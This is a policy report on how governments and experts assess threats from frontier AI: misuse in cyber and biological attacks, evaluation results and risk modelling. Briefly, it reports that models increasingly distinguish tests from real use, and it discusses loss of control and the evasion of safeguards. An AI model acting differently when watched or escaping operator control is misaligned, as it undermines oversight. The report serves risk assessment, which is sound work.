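# How governments come to understand threats from advanced AI: what security agencies need to know and how experts inform them

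## Who knows what about advanced AI, and who has to decide

Governments study threats from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), as they study missiles, epidemics and terrorist groups, to decide what to guard against and how much to spend on it. For AI, that means finding out what the most capable systems can do, who might use them to cause harm, and whether a system might cause harm that nobody intended. Officials have to make these decisions about systems built and mostly held by a handful of companies.

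Advanced AI here means frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about viruses.

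A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. The company developing it trains it by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights until the output improves. Nobody can reliably tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, so the developer has to test it, and tends to learn more the longer it does so. This is the main reason detailed knowledge is concentrated in the companies, whose staff have the weights, the computing power to run them, versions the public has not yet seen, and records of what customers ask for. The expense of developing models also limits how many organizations have this knowledge. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), one set of weights can represent billions of dollars of research and development.

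The companies' knowledge also has gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing has also become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The companies also cannot see each other's internal work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

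Governments have powers and knowledge that AI companies lack. They can prosecute, control exports and place duties on firms. Intelligence agencies have some knowledge of which hostile groups want which weapons and how far those groups have got. Government weapons scientists know which steps stop most people who try to build a weapon, and they keep that knowledge secret for good reason. Suppose a company's tester watches a model explain a laboratory procedure. The tester may not know whether the explanation is textbook material or the one step that a real weapons programme was missing. A government scientist could probably tell, but has never seen the explanation.

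The Federation of American Scientists says public institutions lack "translation capacity", the ability to interpret what AI can do and act on it. Participants at a roundtable it held in July 2025 contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, where the expertise developed inside the state. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes much the same diagnosis and adds that companies have neither the national security expertise nor the commercial incentive to manage these risks in the national interest. Both documents argue for more government capacity, and the Federation's summarizes what about fifty invited people said at one event. They are therefore weak evidence of how large the gap is, though their account of who holds which expertise is hard to dispute.

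In June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI. Its main purpose is to make the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster. It also acknowledges a "capability gap" between the AI that the public can use and the AI that national security staff can use, and tells the agencies to review their purchasing rules to close it. This implies that at least some officials had been working with weaker models than an ordinary subscriber could use.

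Other parts of NSPM-11 are more about understanding AI than using it. Intelligence agencies must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. Agencies must also build partnerships with willing companies, teach their staff what current frontier models can and cannot do, and start a reserve of outside experts. The last three tasks had 120-day deadlines, which passed in early October 2026.

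### What the terms mean

Showing that an AI model can do something harmful does not show that someone will use it to do so. Similarly, anyone can check in a minute that a bolt cutter from a hardware shop will go through a cheap bicycle lock, but whether the bicycle is still there in the morning depends on whether thieves work the street, whether they want this bicycle, whether they already carry an angle grinder, and whether a neighbour would look out of the window.

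An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. A threat model is an explicit written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with what help from AI, and what could stop it. A threat assessment judges how likely and how serious the modelled threat is now, with a stated level of confidence.

Uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already have. A bolt cutter helps a teenager with bare hands a good deal but is almost no help to a thief who already has an angle grinder. So a claim about a model's uplift means little until the person making it says who the user is and what they would use instead, which could be a search engine, a textbook or a skilled friend.

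Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and account checks, that keep a model from giving dangerous help or taking unauthorised actions. Similarly, a shop that worries about theft might keep its cutters behind the counter and ask buyers for a name. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company or government says it will apply stronger measures, just as the shop might decide beforehand that any tool able to cut hardened steel goes behind the counter. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risk as their models improve; most such commitments remain voluntary.

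Loss of control covers situations in which AI systems act outside what their operators intended and the operators cannot promptly correct them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends analysing it separately from misuse. This seems right, because questions about motive and skill don't help when there is no attacker. An old and much simpler case is the Morris Worm, a self-copying program with no machine learning, which in 1988 spread through the early internet well beyond what its creator had intended.

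People mistake what AI can do for what attackers will do with it, and vice versa. At the 2025 roundtable, participants agreed that criminals and state-backed hackers still relied mostly on phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws, although AI models could already do a fair amount of technical work. One participant saw no reason why a rational attacker would build new tools while the old methods still worked. But the participants warned against taking comfort from this, because the models' abilities and reliability were both rising fast. Their judgement applied to mid-2025, and a threat assessment is nearly useless without a date.

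### Secret information

Governments classify information when its release could damage national security. The United States has three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, and other countries have similar systems. To read classified material, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission granted after vetting of finances, foreign contacts, past conduct and the like. They also need a job-related reason to see the material, and usually a secured room and a separate computer network. American law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone works it out, even outside government.

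Classification rules stop an agency from explaining to an uncleared engineer at an AI company why an answer from the company's model alarmed its analysts. They also stop a cleared analyst from typing a classified question into a commercial chatbot. Some of this is changing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 mentions agreements of May 2026 under which eight AI companies are to put their systems on the US military's classified networks. This lets officials use the models on secret material, but it does not give the companies' researchers access to that material.

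### The institutions

Many federal bodies share responsibility for AI security in the United States. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places specialists in federal offices, covers more than a dozen departments and White House offices. Six bodies matter most for understanding the threats, and five of them are American.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified and military networks, and its AI Security Center works with companies on securing AI technology.
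- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government and advises the operators of power, water, banking and other vital services.
- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies and leads their work on foreign AI.
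- The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models and studies their risks.

The mandates of American agencies are not fully consistent. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the government, yet NSPM-11 gives no task to the Commerce Department, which NIST is part of. CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations. It says it focuses on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, whereas the remit of South Korea's AI safety institute explicitly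 includes loss of control, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Responsibilities also shift quickly. According to Horizon, the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before the White House gave it leading roles in AI cybersecurity in June 2026.

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. Its current name comes from an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term as covering exactly the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence. Older documents keep their wording, and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose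 a definition for Congress. The change can cause confusion, because researchers and companies have long used "superintelligence" for something narrower and so far hypothetical, a system far beyond human ability. This report uses "AI", as the statute and other countries do.

### Four gaps between the companies and the state

The most basic gap is in access to models. Before release, an agency may have no access, a few days' access, or access only to the version that customers will get, with its safeguards switched on. Testing that version teaches the agency little about what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. In the United States, access depends on the companies' consent. This remains true under Executive Order 14409 (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), which provides for up to 30 days' access to models that the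 NSA designates for their advanced cyber capabilities. An outsider can observe this gap by asking when the testers received the model, when the public did, and whether the two versions were the same. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish them for anyone to download. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Access to AI models is of little use to an agency that lacks technical skill. Its staff have to judge how reliable a model is, how it fails and how someone might misuse it under real conditions, and a benchmark score doesn't settle any of those questions. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the people and money to do this work. An agency's ability to repeat a company's test, get its own result and identify where the company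 went wrong is a better sign of its skill than its headcount or number of vacancies. The companies are also short of people who understand weapons programmes and foreign intelligence services, and hiring more machine-learning engineers won't fix that.

Companies and government agencies each need threat information from the other. A company may notice that a group of accounts is using its model to probe a power utility, while an agency may know who is behind the accounts but be unable to tell the company. The Federation of American Scientists describes the present exchange as largely voluntary, episodic and asymmetric, which leaves officials dependent on what companies choose to disclose. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to prove insufficient as companies come to have more to lose by being open. According to press reports summarised in the Hindustan Times article *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence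 Force'*, the administration's new task force under the DNI will examine whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The exchange can be measured by the number of reports, the days between a company's discovery and the government's first notice of it, and how often the company gets useful information back.

The speed of AI progress makes the other gaps worse. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about risk arrives slowly. Officials may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for proof. CNAS adds that some protections take a long time to build, so waiting has a downside even when the threat turns out to be some way off. The lag is easy to observe by comparing the date a model with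 a new ability came out with the date an assessment of it reached somebody with the power to act. Outside experts face the same lag. Participants in the roundtable heard in July 2025 that AI agents could complete software tasks of about an hour half the time. When the Federation of American Scientists published its account in January 2026, it had to add a note that the figure had continued to improve rapidly.

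## How a threat model for AI is built

To build a threat model, an analyst traces one way of causing harm from start to finish, using evidence from AI companies, intelligence agencies and specialists in weapons or hacking.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, a familiar formula in national security work. Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their abilities, vulnerability covers the weak points they exploit, and consequence is the harm. These categories are a decent checklist, but they are too broad to show where AI makes a difference. A group that can break into a network but always gets caught there needs different help from a group that can't break in at all, so the analyst has to split the attack into steps.

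Ransomware is a convenient example because it is common. Criminals break into a company's network, copy its files, lock the originals and demand money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models such an attack on a small business, along with eight other cyber scenarios.

### From an actor to a harm

The analyst starts by asking who would attack and why. "Hackers" is too vague an answer, because a bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service differ in almost everything that matters later in the analysis. Murray and colleagues chose a criminal group in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states. Intelligence agencies and the police have to supply most of the evidence about which groups exist, what they want and how often they try, because attackers publish almost nothing about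 themselves and mostly mention their successes. For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, the analyst also needs to know how many of the people who want such a weapon could make one. *Dark Speculation* (2025) repeats an argument that very few people today both want such a weapon and can make one, and that AI could be dangerous by giving those who want one the skills to make it.

The next part of the threat model is access to the AI model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that users can run and retrain open models, whereas a closed model stays on machines its provider controls. Companies have the evidence of how closed models are misused, because they can see which accounts ask suspicious questions and how often someone gets round a refusal. Nobody has comparable records for an open model running on a criminal's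 own computer, so the analyst should assume that a group with suitable hardware can use it.

Specialists in the field then list the tasks that lead to the harm. For cyber attacks they have a public catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics such as gaining entry, running code on the victim's machines and moving through the network. Murray and colleagues kept a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that nothing equivalent exists yet for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or for loss of control. For the weapons, government scientists may be the only people who can check the list. An attack will look easier than it is if the list leaves out a necessary task, or harder if it misses a shortcut.

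For each task, the analyst needs two estimates: the chance of success without AI and the chance with it. Companies and government testers can show what the model does, but a specialist has to judge whether that would help a particular actor with the task. The estimate without AI is getting harder to make. Murray and colleagues based theirs largely on data from before criminals widely used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect such data to run out as attackers make AI part of their ordinary operations. Experiments with recruited participants would then be perhaps the only way to measure uplift.

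The AI company knows how well safeguards such as its refusals and filters work, while the bank, hospital or laboratory supplier knows about its own defences, such as backups, alarms and customer checks. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed defence at one moment, although attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month and even during a single attack.

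The last step is to estimate the size of the harm, which again requires specialists, such as insurers for a ransomware attack or epidemiologists for a virus. Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars, which works for ransomware but less well for an attack on a hospital. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) counts deaths for biological attacks and ties them to the threshold in California's frontier AI law, which is more than 50 deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars of property damage.

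### The arithmetic

Once the steps are on paper, a simple formula connects them:

expected successful attacks = attempts × probability that every step succeeds

In an invented example, groups attempt a five-step attack ten times a year, and each step has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all five steps work is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so an attack succeeds about once every ten years on average. The table shows how AI help changes this rate.

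| Invented case, ten attempts a year | Chance that all five steps succeed | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 40% at each step | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| AI raises every step to 60% | 7.8% | 0.78 |
| AI raises four steps to 60%, the fifth stays at 40% | 5.2% | 0.52 |
| AI raises four steps to 60%, the fifth stays at 2% | 0.26% | 0.03 |

Raising the chance of success at each step from 40% to 60% makes a successful attack more than seven times as likely. The last row is closer to the usual picture of biological weapons, where some of the laboratory work is very hard. AI still makes success about five times as likely in that case, but the rate only rises from one success in roughly 200 years to one in about 40. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that even very large help with information may achieve little in biological attacks while the physical steps stay difficult. It adds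 that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis may turn some of those physical steps into information problems, so the 2% could change.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps like this is correct only if the steps are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose that half of the ten attempts come from skilled groups that succeed at each step 70% of the time, and half from unskilled ones that succeed 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 40%, but the chance that a whole attack succeeds is now 8.4%, about eight times the earlier figure, even with no AI involved. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified", partly because an AI model that is good at writing malware will probably be good at hiding it too. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed once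 the previous one has worked.

AI can also change how many people attempt an attack. If attempts rise from ten to thirty a year and every group has a 60% chance of success at each step, expected successes rise from 0.78 to 2.3 a year. If the twenty newcomers are novices with only a 30% chance at each step, even with AI, they add about 0.05 expected successes a year. Anyone who claims that AI will create more attackers therefore needs to describe how capable the new ones would be.

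### Published risk models

A quantitative risk model is a threat model with an estimate attached to each step. The cyber models by Murray and colleagues are among the most detailed published so far. They calculate an expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They asked experts to estimate how much an attacker's chances would improve with an AI that could solve problems up to a given difficulty.

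Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. The small-business ransomware scenario alone needed 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then drew repeatedly from all the ranges to get a range for the total.

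The best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, but the team had picked scenarios where it expected AI to help attackers, which weakens this evidence. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts expecting AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly to those experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline data. The second reason looks more like a flaw in the method than a finding about attackers. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans predicted a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

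*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes a test of the human review. The team planted three false estimates in a scenario, with matching false reasons, and each time the reviewing expert's comments were closer to the original version. However, the expert knew that some values might be false, and three is a very small sample. The test is some evidence that an alert reviewer catches bad errors, but almost no evidence that the original estimates were right.

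For biology, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models an individual or very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic. The model has six parameters, ranging from the number of people with a given education to the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off. Righetti estimated them himself from case studies, interviews and survey data, then asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) for their own estimates.

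Righetti puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without advanced AI help, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He then imagines a future AI that lets ten more in every hundred science graduates make an influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. With no new countermeasures, the chance rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, partly because he assumes that more of these graduates would try. The reviewers' median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it.

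The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey, of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. They directly estimated the overall risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It was 1.25% in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

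Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By their own reasoning, the experts' forecast should therefore already have been nearer 1.5%. The survey and Righetti's model agree quite well on how much AI adds, but the Institute also helped to run Righetti's survey, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

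### The case against the numbers, and the reply

Some critics think figures like these should stay out of policy altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction by AI is too unlike any past event to estimate its odds from experience, and that there is no theory for calculating them. The argument is weaker against estimates for ransomware, which happens all the time, and estimates for a biological attack that starts an epidemic fall somewhere in between.

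Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects to giving a single probability when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides have a star. Putting the chance of rolling a star at one in three, based on the sides you have seen, hides that range. Similarly, an expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance may have strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. Lohn would have officials ask separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and against it.

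AI threat models are also hard to check. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that worry governments have not happened. Jackson and colleagues warn that very detailed risk models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Many models also cover only a few scenarios, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than a best estimate. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

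Jackson and colleagues also reply that waiting for the events that would test a risk model defeats the purpose of having one. Officials will make decisions anyway, and verbal estimates can obscure as much as numerical ones. Two people can agree that an AI model gives "meaningful uplift" while imagining very different amounts of it. Murray and colleagues argue that writing down figures at least lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two risk models may also give very different estimates of the total damage but rank the possible countermeasures in the same order, and that ranking is often what an official needs to know.

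On balance the reply works for comparisons, such as which step is the bottleneck or which defence does more good, but not for a single figure offered as the reason for a decision, particularly without its range. A middle course is to rate each factor in words and state the confidence in each rating. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) does this for catastrophic terrorism. It finds a "realistic possibility" that AI-enabled coordination will make attempts more frequent, more likely to succeed and more severe, all with low confidence.

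### Common misreadings

Probably the most common mistake in reading a threat claim is to treat a high test score as equivalent to a working weapon. Jackson and colleagues say that benchmarks are most useful for showing that an ability exists, and much less useful for judging how likely or how harmful its use would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that AI help varied between the stages of weapons development, and that laboratory tests may miss the complications of a real weapons programme. In the invented example, a score is evidence about only one or two of the five steps.

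Officials can easily underestimate an AI when it refuses a request. If a chatbot declines to explain how to break into a network, that shows something about its safeguards but not whether it is able to explain. Rescorla rates such safeguards as only modestly effective on closed models, and skilled users can turn to open models instead. The best Chinese open models have historically been six months to a year behind the leading closed ones, so a refusal may still delay an attacker. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use everything the AI can do, so their estimates leave out any protection from safeguards.

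The claim that nobody has seen AI cause this kind of harm is useful evidence only if somebody has looked where the harm would show up, and often nobody has. For example, Jackson and colleagues say that public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. In Lohn's terms, we can't assume that an unseen side of the die is blank, but anyone who claims a threat still has to provide evidence for it.

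### Questions to put to a threat claim

*Converging Risks* recommends five questions for any AI policy proposal, about the actor, the evidence, the kind of risk, what would change the proposer's mind and whether that evidence will come in time. Combined with Lohn's two and the steps above, they make a short list that an official can use without technical training:

- Who would do this, what do they want, and how does anyone know? If there is no attacker, what would the AI system itself have to do?
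- Which AI model is the claim about, on what date and with which safeguards? Could the actor use an open model instead?
- Which steps all have to succeed, and which of them stops most people today?
- How much does AI help at that step, for this actor, compared with the tools they already have?
- Which defences are in the way, and who has tested them?
- If there is a number, who supplied it, what is the range, and does it assume that the steps are independent or that the number of attempts stays the same?
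- How strong is the evidence for the claim, and how strong is the evidence against it?
- What would change your mind, and will we know it before we have to decide?

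## Cyber attack and biological or chemical weapons: what agencies need to know

A government tester can give an AI model a simulated company network, tell it to break in, and see whether it succeeds. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, because that would mean making one. Testers instead use exam questions and harmless laboratory exercises, which are less realistic. An official used to cyber evidence may therefore read too much into a high biology score, while one used to biology may dismiss a cyber result that deserves attention.

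Past attacks are also a much better guide to cyber threats than to biological ones. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that cyber attacks are common and fairly predictable, and that government and industry already have ways to share unclassified information about them. Biological cases are rare, and no such channels exist for them.

### From a software flaw to a whole intrusion

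Many cyber attacks start with a flaw, which is a mistake in a program or in how someone set up a network. Finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, since a defender who finds one first can fix it.

The attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working attack, or exploit, and many flaws never lead to one. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can build a complete exploit for a flaw it is given.

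A whole intrusion is harder still, because the intruder has to learn how the network is laid out, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes, often over days. UK AISI used to rely on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved them 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests only one or two skills in isolation, so UK AISI also built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges.

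### UK AISI's simulated attacks

The first range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

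A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This increase may reflect only a small improvement at each step, because small gains compound over a long chain. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, which they aren't, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts solved |
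|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
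| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. Both it and The Last Ones are easy targets in some respects, because nobody defends them, the model starts with access to the network, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms.

UK AISI built the third range, Zero Energy, to be much harder, with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route for the attacker to find. Building and securing it took five months, and UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). On December 1, 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The models tested their own hypotheses and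 built their own tools, behavior UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Press headlines reported a time of about five hours, but that was the fastest run, which cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both costs are tiny compared with that of a skilled team.

The test has several weaknesses. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no security staff. The range was also small, with no cloud services and none of the old equipment found on most real networks. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error let the models reach internal systems sooner than the designers intended, though still without a password. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the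 models could get in from outside. The lack of security staff probably matters more, because a competent team might notice an intruder that spends 15 hours experimenting on its network.

UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This reasonably describes the models' ability, which larger budgets or a human partner could improve, but the result is not a minimum estimate of the danger to a well-guarded company. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

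### How fast cyber ability is growing

UK AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had shortened to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

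These figures rest on fairly limited data. Human experts timed just over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. UK AISI also capped the computing effort at a low level to keep results comparable over the years, which understates what recent models can do. But leaving out any single earlier model only moves the 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0, and data on software tasks from the research group METR give 4.2 months. An agency can safely plan on change within months, but it can't use the trend to predict the date when a model will manage a particular attack.

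### What an agency has to add to a cyber result

None of these tests shows who can use the models. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to selected cyber defenders, and in June 2026 the US government briefly forced the company to withdraw it altogether. UK AISI tested the Astra models without safeguards, so its result applies to attackers who can get round the safeguards, steal the models or find equivalent ones. Agencies need company records and intelligence to estimate how many attackers can do so.

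Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. UK AISI's figures partly support them, because GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did. But this is hardly reassuring, since it means two companies had a model this capable by May.

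Open-weight models widen access further, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. UK AISI says open models with comparable cyber abilities may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. That fits Rescorla's view that the best Chinese open models lag by six months to a year. If so, company safeguards would give defenders some protection for about a year at most.

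How much defenders can do in that year depends on how quickly they repair their systems. Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", and to take systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. The NCSC regards cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Some hospitals and water companies can't follow Haigh's advice, and a test of an AI model can't show how far short they fall. An agency such as CISA has to find out from the operators which systems they patch late or never, and what would stop working if they switched those systems off.

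Agencies also need to watch what attackers do. The experts at the 2025 roundtable thought most hackers still had little reason to abandon their old methods. By December 2026, The Jakarta Post was reporting separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a better phishing email to an intrusion that a model ran by itself, so agencies need to investigate each case before treating it as evidence for the threat that UK AISI tested.

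### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

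The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a stocked laboratory but no instructions. Their five tasks together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they used is common in gene therapy. The main measure of success was whether participants finished the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 managed this (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to AI multiplying them by 2.6.

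Before the trial, biology experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both predictions were far too high, but the rough doubling they predicted is still inside the interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial therefore does not prove that AI is no help to novices.

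The results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A combined analysis, which the team had not planned in advance, suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

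The trial left out some of the hardest parts of what a real attacker would have to do, because Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks, practise with AI for more than the four hours of training that participants received, and use newer models. The trial is therefore a decent baseline for mid-2025 but a poor guide to the worst case in late 2026.

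### Question tests in biology and chemistry

Test scores look much more alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hersman cites the finding that by 2025 frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, but adds that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

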